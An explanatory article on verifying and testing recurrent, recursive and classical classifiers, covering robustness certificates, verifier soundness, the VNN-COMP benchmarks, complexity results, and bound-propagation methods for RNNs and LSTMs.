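# Verifying and testing recursive and recurrent neural networks, support vector machines, nearest-neighbour and naive Bayes classifiers

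## What does it mean to verify or test a trained model?

Verifying a machine-learning model means proving that its output satisfies a stated condition for every input in a stated set. Testing means running the model on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. Engineers have long verified and tested software and hardware, but doing so for neural networks is recent. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018, revised 2020) reviews 202 papers, most of which appeared after 2017. Most of this research concerns feedforward networks that classify images. The same questions arise for recurrent and recursive networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly along a sequence or a tree, and for three older methods: support vector machines, k-nearest neighbours and naive Bayes.

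### A classifier as a function

After training, a classifier is a fixed function f. It takes a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel or the details of a loan application, and returns one label from a finite set. Many classifiers compute a score for every label and return the one with the highest score. Even if the function has millions of parameters, it is ordinary arithmetic, so a precise statement about it is either true or false.

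It is hard to find a statement about a trained model that is worth proving. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a network that classifies pictures of animals, which is correct if it labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats. But nobody can write a formula that defines which arrays of pixels show a dog, and if such a formula existed, the network would probably be unnecessary.

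Researchers therefore prove narrower things. They may ask whether a loan decision stays the same when only the applicant's gender changes, or whether a small network always agrees with the large one it is meant to replace. The property that dominates the literature is local robustness, which holds if the model's answer stays the same for every input within a stated set around a given input. The set is usually a ball, meaning all inputs x′ whose distance from x is at most some number ε:

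f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Distance can be measured in different ways. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the list, so an L∞ ball is a box in which each pixel may change by up to ε independently of the others. The L2 distance is straight-line distance, and the L1 distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. Interest in the property grew out of failures at very small distances. Huang and colleagues reproduce a case in which changing one pixel made a network classify a green traffic light as red.

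The robustness radius of x is the distance from x to the nearest input that the model classifies differently. A certificate is a proof, produced by an algorithm, that a property holds for a given model and input set. A certificate of local robustness at distance ε shows that the radius is at least ε, and finding an input at distance d that the model classifies differently from x shows that the radius is at most d.

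*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A model that is confidently wrong at x may have a certificate that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Papers therefore usually report the share of test inputs that the model both classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying the same way within ε. *Lipschitz Thinking* also distinguishes being robust from being easy to certify. For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the distance to the decision boundary, so certificates take almost no computation, but the distances may be tiny. A heavily trained network may be robust even if there is no practical way to prove it.

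### Tests and the missing oracle

If each pixel in a 28 by 28 greyscale image can go up or down by one brightness level or stay the same, there are 3^784 possible images, more than 10^374. No set of tests can cover them all, which is why Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, repeat an old rule of software engineering that testing can demonstrate faults but cannot guarantee their absence. But a single image among them that the model labels differently from the original is enough to disprove local robustness at that distance, so many verifiers look for such a counterexample before they attempt a proof.

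Every test needs a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether an observed output is correct. A program that sorts numbers has a simple oracle, which checks that the output contains the same numbers in ascending order. For a learned model, the obstacle that Bollig describes returns, because people train models on examples when they have no rule that gives the right answer. A person can label each test input by hand, but this is slow and limits the tests to inputs that somebody has looked at.

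Huang and colleagues define an error as a disagreement between the network and a human judge. To replace the judge, they assume that any input within distance d of an input whose correct label is known should have the same label. A computer can then generate and check millions of tests. The assumption is hard to dispute for faint changes in pixel brightness, but it needs a separate argument for a replaced word in a sentence or a changed value in a medical record. Verification of local robustness relies on the same assumption, because it proves that the network's answer stays constant, which is desirable only where the correct answer stays constant too.

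### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier takes a model, a set of inputs and a property. It reports that the property holds, that it fails (usually with a counterexample), or that the result is unknown. A verifier is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it doesn't. It is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always reported "unknown" would be sound.

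Two tools in the yearly competition for neural network verifiers illustrate a lack of completeness and a lack of soundness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately minimal entry, SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample and then computes bounds on the network's output. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, it returns "unknown". The method is sound but incomplete. Another entry, SobolBox, samples inputs spread evenly over the set, uses optimisation to push the most extreme outputs further, and reports that the property holds if the range it has found contains no violation. An untried input could still violate the property, and SobolBox's developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

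In the competition, a verifier earns 10 points for a correct answer, gets none for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Wrong answers can be hard to detect because nobody knows the correct answers to difficult problems in advance. Two sets of test problems are meant to catch faulty verifiers. SAT ReLU turns 100 random logic formulas, half of them satisfiable, into small networks, so the correct answers are known from the construction. SoundnessBench includes networks with built-in counterexamples that the standard search methods have trouble finding.

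Rounding is a further problem because many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, whereas the network runs in finite-precision arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample extremely close to the boundary may count as valid or invalid depending on numerical details of the execution. An algorithm proven sound for real numbers therefore gives a slightly weaker guarantee about the network as it runs on a machine.

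### The models

A feedforward network is a stack of layers, each of which feeds only later layers, so an input passes through once. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

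A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time, for instance a sentence word by word. At each step it uses the same weights to compute a new hidden state, a list of numbers, from the current element and the previous hidden state. The best-known variety is the long short-term memory (LSTM), whose gates control what the state keeps, adds and outputs.

A recursive network applies the same unit at every node of a tree, from the leaves to the root. In the grammatical tree of a sentence, for example, the leaves are words. The unit computes a list of numbers for each phrase, and finally for the whole sentence, from the lists for its parts.

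A recurrent network is a recursive network whose tree is a chain. The names are easy to confuse, and both shorten to RNN. *Long Short-Term Memory Over Tree Structures* (Zhu, Sobhani and Guo, 2015) uses "RNN" for recurrent networks and "RvNN" for recursive ones. In one paragraph on a single research gap, the survey by Huang and colleagues lists "recursive" networks among the neglected models and a few sentences later discusses "recurrent" ones, probably meaning the same thing. The distinction matters for proofs because a method that works for every tree also works for chains, but a method built for chains may not work for other trees.

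A support vector machine separates two classes by the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Only some of the training examples, the support vectors, determine the boundary. A kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, allows the boundary to curve.

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training examples, so it has no training phase in the usual sense. For a new input, it finds the k closest stored examples and returns their most common label.

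A naive Bayes classifier estimates from the training data how common each class is, and how common each feature value is within each class. For a new input, it multiplies the relevant estimates for each class and returns the class with the largest product. It is called "naive" because it assumes that the features are independent within each class.

Zhu and colleagues compared several of these methods on the task of sorting sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. Naive Bayes classified 41.0% of the sentences correctly, a support vector machine 40.7%, a basic recursive network 43.2%, and their own tree-structured LSTM 48.0%.

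### One neuron by hand

The main techniques for feedforward networks fit into an example with a single ReLU. Bollig gives a small network that computes the larger of two numbers by means of the identity

max(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2.

Suppose the given input is (0.5, 0.5) and each number may change by up to 0.1, so that both lie in [0.4, 0.6]. The largest possible output is 0.6, so it is easy to see how far each method's estimate is from the true maximum.

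Interval arithmetic replaces every number with the smallest and largest values it can take. The value before the ReLU is z = x1 − x2. It is smallest when x1 is smallest and x2 is largest, 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and largest in the opposite case, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The ReLU's output therefore lies in [0, 0.2]. Adding x2, which lies in [0.4, 0.6], gives [0.4, 0.8]. The sum cannot reach 0.8, because that would require x2 to be 0.6, while the ReLU can only give 0.2 if x2 is 0.4. The interval includes 0.8 because interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x2 as unrelated.

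Linear relaxation keeps some of that connection. It replaces the nonlinear function by a linear upper and a linear lower bound that hold over a given range. For a ReLU whose input ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, Le and colleagues give the tightest upper line, which passes through the points (l, 0) and (u, u). Its slope is u/(u − l) and its intercept is −lu/(u − l). Here the slope is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and the intercept 0.04/0.4 = 0.1, so

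ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.1 for every z in [−0.2, 0.2].

Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 bounds the ReLU from below. Substituting x1 − x2 for z in the upper line bounds the output from above by 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.1 + x2. Half of x2 cancels, leaving 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 0.1, which is at most 0.7. The remaining error of 0.1 is the height of the upper line above the ReLU at z = 0.

A case split removes the error. If z is at least zero, the ReLU leaves it unchanged and the output is x1. Otherwise, the ReLU gives zero and the output is x2. Neither x1 nor x2 can exceed 0.6.

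| Method | Output range | Is the output at most 0.75? | Is the output at most 0.65? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [0.4, 0.8] | unknown | unknown |
| Linear relaxation | [0.4, 0.7] | proved | unknown |
| Split into two cases | [0.4, 0.6] | proved | proved |

Intervals and linear bounds are both forms of abstract interpretation, which computes with simple sets that contain all possible values instead of with single values. The method is sound because the sets always contain the true values. They also contain impossible values, which makes the method incomplete, and this excess tends to grow from layer to layer. For a toy network in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025), interval arithmetic gives an output range of [−56, 32], while the exact range is [−33.0, 18.89].

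### The price of an exact answer

Splitting one neuron produced two cases. Splitting k neurons can produce 2^k cases, so fifty neurons can produce more than 10^15. Such growth is probably unavoidable in general, because deciding whether some input in a given set leads a ReLU network to an output in a given set is NP-complete. This means that someone with the right hint can check a "yes" answer quickly, and that an algorithm that solved every instance quickly would give us fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

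Katz and colleagues published the result in 2017. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them. The original hint was the input itself, but Katz and colleagues had not shown that a suitable input can always be written down briefly. Sälzer and Lange used a different hint, the list of which ReLUs are active. Once that list is fixed the whole network is linear, and linear programming settles the rest in polynomial time. (The case split above is this argument with one neuron.)

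For the other half, the proof encodes a logic puzzle with true-or-false variables as a network. A network accepts any real number as input, so the encoding needs a component that allows only 0 and 1. The original component also allowed every value in between. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with one that computes |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which is zero only at 0 and 1.

Making the network smaller makes the problem easier only in extreme cases. Sälzer and Lange showed that it stays hard with a single layer, though it becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, proved it NP-complete for deep networks with only four neurons per layer and one input between 0 and 1. It is easy with one neuron per layer, and its complexity with two or three is an open question. These results concern the search for a counterexample.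 Deciding whether a property holds for every input is coNP-complete, which is no easier in practice.

Verifiers therefore trade precision for speed. Interval arithmetic is the fastest method but gives the loosest bounds. Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds, especially if the verifier also tunes the slopes α of the lower lines, and takes more computation. Complete verifiers often add branch and bound, which computes quick bounds first and splits a neuron into its two cases only where those bounds are inconclusive. The choice of which neuron to split matters a lot, and *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) studies that choice.

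Verification is hard in the worst case, but it can still succeed on many real networks. Ladner and colleagues report a trial of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, it left 2,994 undecided, or about 5%. The share was 14% for the worst of the six networks. All six had been through certified training, which aims to produce networks whose robustness a verifier can prove.

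## Why has the work concentrated on feedforward networks and images?

Huang and colleagues observed in their list of future challenges that most effort had gone into feedforward networks, with image classification as one of the main tasks. They called for research on "recursive" networks and other learning algorithms, naming support vector machines, k-nearest neighbours and naive Bayes. They cited a few attacks on recurrent networks but noted less work on verification, testing and interpretability. They also mentioned reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. Most such systems store what they have learned in a feedforward network, so existing methods can analyse one decision at a time. However, the reward may depend on a very long series of decisions.

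The passage gives no count or reason. Other papers document some of the likely reasons. Further explanations fit the dates but are guesses.

### How large is the imbalance?

Huang and colleagues define a deep neural network as a feedforward one, so their 202 papers cannot show how rare other work was. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) gives a more useful count because it covers both deep and classical methods. Of the 144 papers it collected, which appeared between 2007 and June 2019, 56 (38.9%) presented techniques for deep learning alone and 88 for machine learning in general, including deep learning. Research on testing was therefore less lopsided than Huang and colleagues' remark suggests. But the general group also includes techniques that work with any classifier, so 88 is not the number of papers about support vector machines or naive Bayes.

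Zhang and colleagues found a much larger imbalance between types of task. Of the papers, 119 tested models that learn from labelled examples, three tested models that learn from unlabelled data, and one tested reinforcement learning. Yet a Google Scholar search for "reinforcement learning" gave about 2.6 million hits, compared with 1.6 million for "supervised learning". One reason they suggest is that labels make it easier to judge whether a test has found anything. If so, researchers chose what to test based more on the available oracle than on how widely each method was studied.

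The organisers of the yearly neural network verification competition publish a list of benchmarks, each a set of related networks and properties. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 benchmarks, and Ladner and colleagues list 30 for 2026.

| Benchmarks | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25 | 30 |
| Image classification as the stated task | 5 | 6 |
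| Include a vision transformer | 3 | 3 |
| Described as recurrent | 0 | 0 |

The 2026 figures are slightly uncertain because Ladner and colleagues give no architecture for four new benchmarks. Judging by their names, two of the four reuse older networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions.

The benchmark tasks vary more than the architectures. Besides images, they cover power grids, database lookups, malware and the control of aircraft and drones. Even a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and computes how strongly each should influence the others, is feedforward in the sense used here, because the input passes through once. The competition is only for neural networks, so the absence of classical learners from the list is not evidence of how much research they receive elsewhere.

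### Classical learners came first

Researchers studied attacks on older methods before they turned to deep networks, so the order of study does not explain the concentration on deep networks. In 2004, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled spam filtering in *Adversarial Classification* as a game between a naive Bayes classifier and a spammer who incurs a penalty for changing a message. In 2005, Lowd and Meek padded spam with words common in legitimate mail in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. Without any feedback from the filter, an attacker could get half of the blocked messages through by adding 150 words or fewer.

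In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013), Biggio and colleagues attacked support vector machines and small neural networks that detect malicious PDF files. Their method follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input alters the classifier's score fastest. At the end of that year, Szegedy and colleagues posted *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, which made such attacks on deep image classifiers famous.

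Testing followed a similar order. In 2007, according to Zhang and colleagues, Murphy and colleagues raised the problem of testing machine-learning programs. By 2009, Xie and colleagues were testing implementations of k-nearest neighbours and naive Bayes with metamorphic relations, which specify how an output should respond to a known change in the input. The first paper on testing deep networks by examining their internal activity appeared in 2017.

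Classical learners had been studied earlier, but interest in the whole subject grew rapidly after deep networks became successful, and most of the newcomers worked on deep networks. Zhang and colleagues found that 85% of the papers they collected had appeared since 2016. Early researchers on spam and malware mostly looked for attacks and defences, whereas proofs about all inputs in a neighbourhood became a large research programme only with neural networks.

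### Famous failures and a convenient distance

Papers on verification usually begin with adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model answer wrongly. Huang and colleagues treat resistance to them as a basic requirement for certifying a network. The same motive appears in work on recurrent networks. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, cite an attack that changes a single pixel, even though their verifier also handles speech and text. These citations are good evidence of what motivated researchers, but they cannot show that they would have studied other models if the famous failures had occurred elsewhere.

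Images also came with a convenient specification, the ball of small pixel changes around an image. Huang and colleagues explain that the ideal distance would match human perception, but perception is hard to measure, so researchers use standard distances such as L2 and L∞. Some measures are designed to reflect how similar two images look, but they take more computation and may lack the simple gradients that many methods need.

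The competition's one language benchmark, safeNLP, shows how much work is needed without such a distance. Its proposers took sentences from two collections, one of questions asking whether a chatbot is human and the other of medical queries. They generated variants of each sentence by altering characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. They used another model to convert every variant into a list of numbers, then drew the smallest box around each sentence's variants in a 30-dimensional space. The property to verify is that a classifier gives the same label everywhere in that box. Some points in the box may not correspond to a sentence with the right meaning, a separate problem that hardly arises with faint changes to pixels.

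The network in safeNLP is small and feedforward, with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. All the language processing happens before verification begins.

A pixel ball can explain the preference for images, but not much of the preference for feedforward networks. A support vector machine that classifies digits can use the same ball, and so can a recurrent network that receives the image in pieces.

### ReLU and the solvers

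The mathematics gives a better reason for the neglect of recurrent networks. Exact methods rely on splitting each ReLU into two linear cases, but recurrent networks traditionally use smooth curves. In the notation of Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, a basic recurrent network computes its hidden state as

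h_t = φ(W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t + b),

where x_t is the current element of the sequence, h_{t−1} is the previous hidden state, the W's and b are trained weights, and φ is typically tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Cutting such a curve in two gives two shorter curves, and no finite number of cuts makes the pieces straight.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer describe which activation functions each kind of solver can handle. Methods that compute the exact set of possible outputs generally require ReLUs or other functions made of straight pieces, and so do methods that encode the network as linear constraints with some whole-number variables. Solvers that combine logic with arithmetic can in principle handle smooth curves, but they then need much more computation and lose completeness. LSTMs are even harder to verify, because their gates multiply two varying quantities. Lin and colleagues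 identify this product as a main obstacle, because a verifier must enclose a curved surface between planes instead of a curve between lines.

The order in which methods appeared fits this explanation. Lin and colleagues describe three recurrent verifiers that adapted ideas from feedforward ones. POPQORN (2019) drew on a feedforward method from 2018, Cert-RNN (2021) on another from 2018, and Prover (2021) on one from 2019. These delays of one to three years suggest that researchers solved the simpler case first and then extended it.

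But recurrence does not rule out the standard tools. Hamelbeck and Schiffer turn a recurrent network over a fixed number of steps into a feedforward network with one layer per step, and some recurrent networks use ReLUs. Difficulty also cannot explain why support vector machines, k-nearest neighbours and naive Bayes received so little attention, since a linear support vector machine is far easier to verify than a network with thousands of ReLUs. Perhaps researchers found some classical models too easy to be interesting and, after about 2012, too old-fashioned to prioritize, but none of these papers offers evidence for this.

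### Benchmarks, formats and votes

Many papers use the same two collections of images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Using the same data makes it easier to compare a new method with old ones. Zhang and colleagues found that most testing papers used only one or two datasets, possibly because training and testing models takes a lot of resources.

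Work on verifying recurrent networks also uses images. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, reshape CIFAR-10 photographs into sequences of 8 to 32 steps. They also use MNIST digits recorded as pen strokes, which are a more natural sequence. Reshaped photographs allow comparison with earlier work, but they test little of what people build recurrent networks for.

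The opposite substitution occurs in the competition, where a benchmark from Collins Aerospace uses feedforward networks for what would be an obvious task for a recurrent network. They predict the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor readings over time. The benchmark has three networks, all convolutional, a feedforward design common in image recognition, and each takes a fixed window of readings at once.

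In at least one case, the limits of the tools determined which model went into the competition. A learned index is a database component that predicts where a record is stored. The original design arranges several networks in a tree, and the output of the first decides which one runs next. This is not a recursive network, because the networks in the tree are different. Kaulen and colleagues report that switching between networks was inconvenient or impossible for verifiers to handle, so the proposers trained one larger network to replace the tree.

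The file format also imposed limits. Until 2026 the competition specified properties in VNN-LIB 1.0, which could not express a property involving several applications of the same network. Proposers of other benchmarks worked around the format's gaps by adding layers to the networks. Version 2.0 removes many of these restrictions, and four of the 2026 benchmarks exist only in the new format. But the old format cannot be the whole explanation, because a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps can be written out as a feedforward one.

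The teams did not vote recurrent networks out either. A benchmark enters the main track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and the extended track if it gets at least one vote. Teams have an incentive to choose problems that their own tools can solve, but every benchmark received at least one vote in both years, so a recurrent benchmark would have appeared on the list if anyone had proposed it. Evidently, nobody did in 2025. Lack of tool support was not the main obstacle. The developers of α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV, which finished first, third and fifth in the main track in 2026, all state that their tools support recurrent networks.

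### Self-driving cars and research money

Researchers had a practical reason to study image classifiers, beyond their convenience. Self-driving cars depend heavily on classifying what a camera sees, and Huang and colleagues write that public concern grew especially after fatal accidents involving these cars. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Banerjee and colleagues of 5,328 occasions on which a problem caused a human to take over from an autonomous vehicle. Faults in the machine-learning system accounted for 64% of them, and mistakes in interpreting images, such as missing a traffic light or a lane marking, accounted for 44% of the total.

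It is harder to show that funding followed the same pattern. Huang and colleagues acknowledge British funding for work on offshore robotics and on measuring test coverage for AI. Two companies paid the computing costs of the 2026 competition, and its organisers also acknowledge support from the US Air Force, the US National Science Foundation, the US defence research agency DARPA and the German Research Foundation. Safety-critical systems are a common theme, but the acknowledgements don't link the money to images or feedforward networks. The claim that perception systems drew the funding is plausible but is an inference.

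### After 2025

Researchers who work on recurrent networks still report the imbalance. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that verification had mainly focused on feedforward networks. Hamelbeck and Schiffer called methods for bounding how strongly a recurrent network can amplify a change in its input "less mature" than those for feedforward networks. Such remarks are standard in the introductions of papers meant to fill the gap, so they deserve some caution, but the competition's benchmarks show the same imbalance.

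The experiments also differ in scale. The basic recurrent networks that Lin and Hong verified in 2026 have at most 128 hidden units, and their LSTMs have at most 32 units and seven steps. The largest image classifier in the competition has 138 million parameters. The comparison is rough because some of the problems for that classifier allow only one pixel to change.

Some of the attention has moved to transformers, the architecture behind current large language models. The competition has had a benchmark for vision transformers since 2023. Its two networks have only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters each, and the proposers replaced one of the standard components with another because full transformers are difficult to verify. In 2026, the team behind the verifier NeuralSAT published a paper on verifying large GPT models. Bollig's lecture notes cover both recurrent networks and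 transformers, and α,β-CROWN and PyRAT accept both. Recurrent networks are the older architecture, but unlike transformers they are not among the shared benchmarks. The commercial importance of language models may well be the reason, though this is not stated in the competition reports.

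## How is a recurrent network verified over a fixed number of steps?

Most verifiers for recurrent networks begin by fixing the length of the sequence. A network that reads seven elements applies the same update seven times, so one can "unroll" it into a feedforward network with seven layers that share the same weights. Hamelbeck and Schiffer point out that the standard training algorithm also computes gradients through the unrolled network. A proof about the unrolled network covers only sequences of the chosen length.

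The property usually verified is a version of local robustness. Given a sequence x_1, …, x_m, each element (often called a frame) may change by up to ε, and the verifier must show that the label stays the same for every combination of such changes. If the network uses ReLUs, it can be unrolled and verified with the exact methods for feedforward networks. Akintunde and colleagues did this in 2019 with linear constraints and integer variables, according to *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020). Networks with smooth activation functions, including LSTMs, need approximate bounds.

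### Why unrolling does not make the problem easy

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) describe *POPQORN* as the first verifier with guarantees for recurrent networks. They explain that earlier verifiers assumed that the whole input enters at the bottom layer. In an unrolled network, a new frame enters at every layer, so each step adds uncertainty to what the hidden state already carries. Every layer also has the same weights, so a step that widens the bounds does so each time the network applies it.

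A linear example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose that the hidden state consists of two numbers, a and b, and that each step rotates the point (a, b) by 45 degrees:

a′ = (a − b)/√2  and  b′ = (a + b)/√2.

The network has no activation functions and receives no new inputs. At the start, a and b both lie between −1 and 1, so the possible states form a square. Interval arithmetic finds the largest a′ by taking the largest a and the smallest b, which gives 2/√2 = √2. The new box is [−√2, √2] in both directions.

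After one step, this is the smallest box that contains the true set, because the rotated square stands on one of its corners. But the second step starts from the whole box, including corners that no state can reach. Two rotations turn the square onto itself, so a and b are back between −1 and 1, whereas interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2]. Ten rotations also turn the square onto itself, but by then the box is (√2)^10 = 32 times too wide.

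Interval bounds can grow even when the network gradually forgets its earlier state. If each step also shrinks the state to 0.8 times its size, the true range after ten steps is about [−0.11, 0.11], but interval arithmetic gives about [−3.4, 3.4]. New inputs add to the error. If the state instead starts at zero and does not shrink, and each step adds an unknown amount of up to ε to both numbers, neither number can exceed about 12.1ε after ten steps, but interval arithmetic gives a bound of 74.8ε.

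In the first version of the example, a verifier can avoid the error by keeping a formula instead of a box. Ten rotations by 45 degrees amount to one rotation by 90 degrees, so the final a is −b_0, where b_0 is the initial value of b, and it lies between −1 and 1. Verifiers for recurrent networks use the same idea, but a real network applies a nonlinear function at every step. The verifier must replace each function's curve with straight lines, and the formula must account for the resulting approximation error through the end of the sequence.

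### The backward bound for two steps

Ko and colleagues derive such a formula by working backwards from the output. Consider a basic recurrent network that reads two frames and then computes a score F for one class:

h_1 = φ(z_1), with z_1 = W_h h_0 + W_x x_1 + b

h_2 = φ(z_2), with z_2 = W_h h_1 + W_x x_2 + b

F = w·h_2 + d.

The verifier first finds the range of every entry of z_1 and z_2 by a similar calculation that starts from z_1 or z_2 instead of F. On each range, it bounds φ by a line from above and a line from below.

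To find an upper bound on F, the verifier looks at the sign of each weight in w. Where the weight is positive, a larger entry of h_2 raises the score, so it uses the upper line. Where the weight is negative, it uses the lower line. Let Λ_2 be the row of weights, each multiplied by the slope of the chosen line, and let η_2 be the sum of the weights multiplied by the intercepts. Then

F ≤ Λ_2 z_2 + η_2 + d = Λ_2 W_h h_1 + Λ_2 W_x x_2 + Λ_2 b + η_2 + d.

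The only nonlinear part left is h_1. The row Λ_2 W_h now has the same role that w had before, so the verifier chooses lines for the first step by the signs of its entries. Multiplying those entries by the chosen slopes gives Λ_1, and the intercepts give η_1:

F ≤ Λ_1 W_h h_0 + Λ_1 W_x x_1 + Λ_2 W_x x_2 + (Λ_1 + Λ_2) b + η_1 + η_2 + d.

The right-hand side is linear in both frames. Its largest value is therefore its value at the original frames plus

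ε‖Λ_1 W_x‖ + ε‖Λ_2 W_x‖.

If ε limits the change to each number separately (an L∞ ball), the double bars mean the sum of the absolute values of the entries. For an L2 ball, they mean Euclidean length.

Swapping the upper and lower lines gives a lower bound on F. The network is robust at ε if the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bounds for all the others. The same recursion works for any number of steps. Because the lines depend on ε, no formula gives the largest ε that passes the test, so Ko and colleagues find it by repeatedly trying a value and adjusting it up or down.

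The formula also shows why changes to early frames are harder to certify. The coefficients of x_1 contain a factor W_h that those of x_2 lack, and in a sequence of m frames the first passes through the recurrent weights m − 1 times. When Ryou and colleagues allowed changes to only one of seven frames at a time, the largest change that each verifier they tried could certify was smaller for early frames than for late ones.

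### The products inside an LSTM

An LSTM has two states, a cell state c_t that serves as its memory and a hidden state h_t that it passes to the next step and to the output. In the notation of Lin and colleagues, one step computes

f_t = σ(W_f [h_{t−1}, x_t] + b_f)  (forget gate)

i_t = σ(W_i [h_{t−1}, x_t] + b_i)  (input gate)

o_t = σ(W_o [h_{t−1}, x_t] + b_o)  (output gate)

c̃_t = tanh(W_C [h_{t−1}, x_t] + b_C)  (candidate memory)

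c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ c̃_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t).

The square brackets join two lists into one, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so each gate multiplies the entries of a list by numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of the old memory remains, the input gate sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate sets how much of the memory the cell outputs.

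A verifier could bound each σ and tanh between two lines, but the products would remain. Two of them have the form σ(x)·tanh(y), namely the input gate times the candidate and the output gate times the squashed memory. The third, the forget gate times the old memory, has the form σ(x)·y. The verifier encloses the curved surface of each product between two planes:

A_l x + B_l y + C_l ≤ σ(x)·tanh(y) ≤ A_u x + B_u y + C_u

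for all x and y in their ranges. Once it has the planes, the backward calculation proceeds as before. An LSTM with 32 units that reads seven frames contains 672 such products, so it needs 1,344 planes. Ryou and colleagues note that the best planes have no closed formula. Most of the progress since 2019 has come from finding better planes, or finding them faster.

### Five ways to place the planes

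POPQORN searches for each plane by gradient descent, which is slow because it adjusts the plane in small steps. On a server with 16 graphics processors, certifying 1,000 digits took about four hours for LSTMs that read four frames and a day for LSTMs that read 14. Ko and colleagues compared the certified radii with the distances at which an attack succeeded. The true robustness radius lies between the two. The averages below are for LSTMs with 32 units and L∞ changes to handwritten digits.

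| Frames | Certified radius | Distance of successful attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

A better attack might close part of the gap between the attack distance and the certified radius. But with more frames, the attack distance rises while the certified radius falls by half, as one would expect if the bounds get looser at every step.

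*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) replaced this search with rules. According to Lin and colleagues, it uses tangents to bound σ and tanh with tighter lines, and it bounds the products case by case. It builds on a verifier for feedforward networks that uses zonotopes. A zonotope describes each number as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns, so two numbers that depend on the same unknown can partly cancel, as they must in the rotation example. Cert-RNN gave better results than POPQORN.

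Prover, the verifier by Ryou and colleagues, places a plane by solving a small linear program. It samples 100 points from the ranges of x and y and finds the plane that stays below the surface at all of them with the smallest total distance to the surface at those points. Since the surface may dip below the plane between samples, Prover then computes the largest violation exactly and lowers the plane by that amount. For σ(x)·y, the surface minus a plane is saddle-shaped and has no lowest point in the interior, so checking the edges is enough. For σ(x)·tanh(y), the candidates in the interior are roots of a polynomial of degree four.

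A plane that fits one product as closely as possible may still be a poor choice for the whole network. Prover therefore computes five planes for each bound, one from samples of the whole rectangle and four from triangles within it. A weighted average of valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane, so Prover can use gradient descent to search for the weights that best help prove the property. In a small example from Ryou and colleagues with a single LSTM cell, the goal is to prove that one output always exceeds another. The best individual planes give a lower bound of −0.11 on the difference between the outputs, which is too low to prove this. Averaging the planes raises the bound to 0.01, which is enough because it is positive.

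Prover was also compared with POPQORN on ten digits, each cut into seven frames, with changes to the first frame. POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per digit, Prover with single planes took 65, and Prover with averaged planes took 348. Both versions of Prover certified larger changes than POPQORN.

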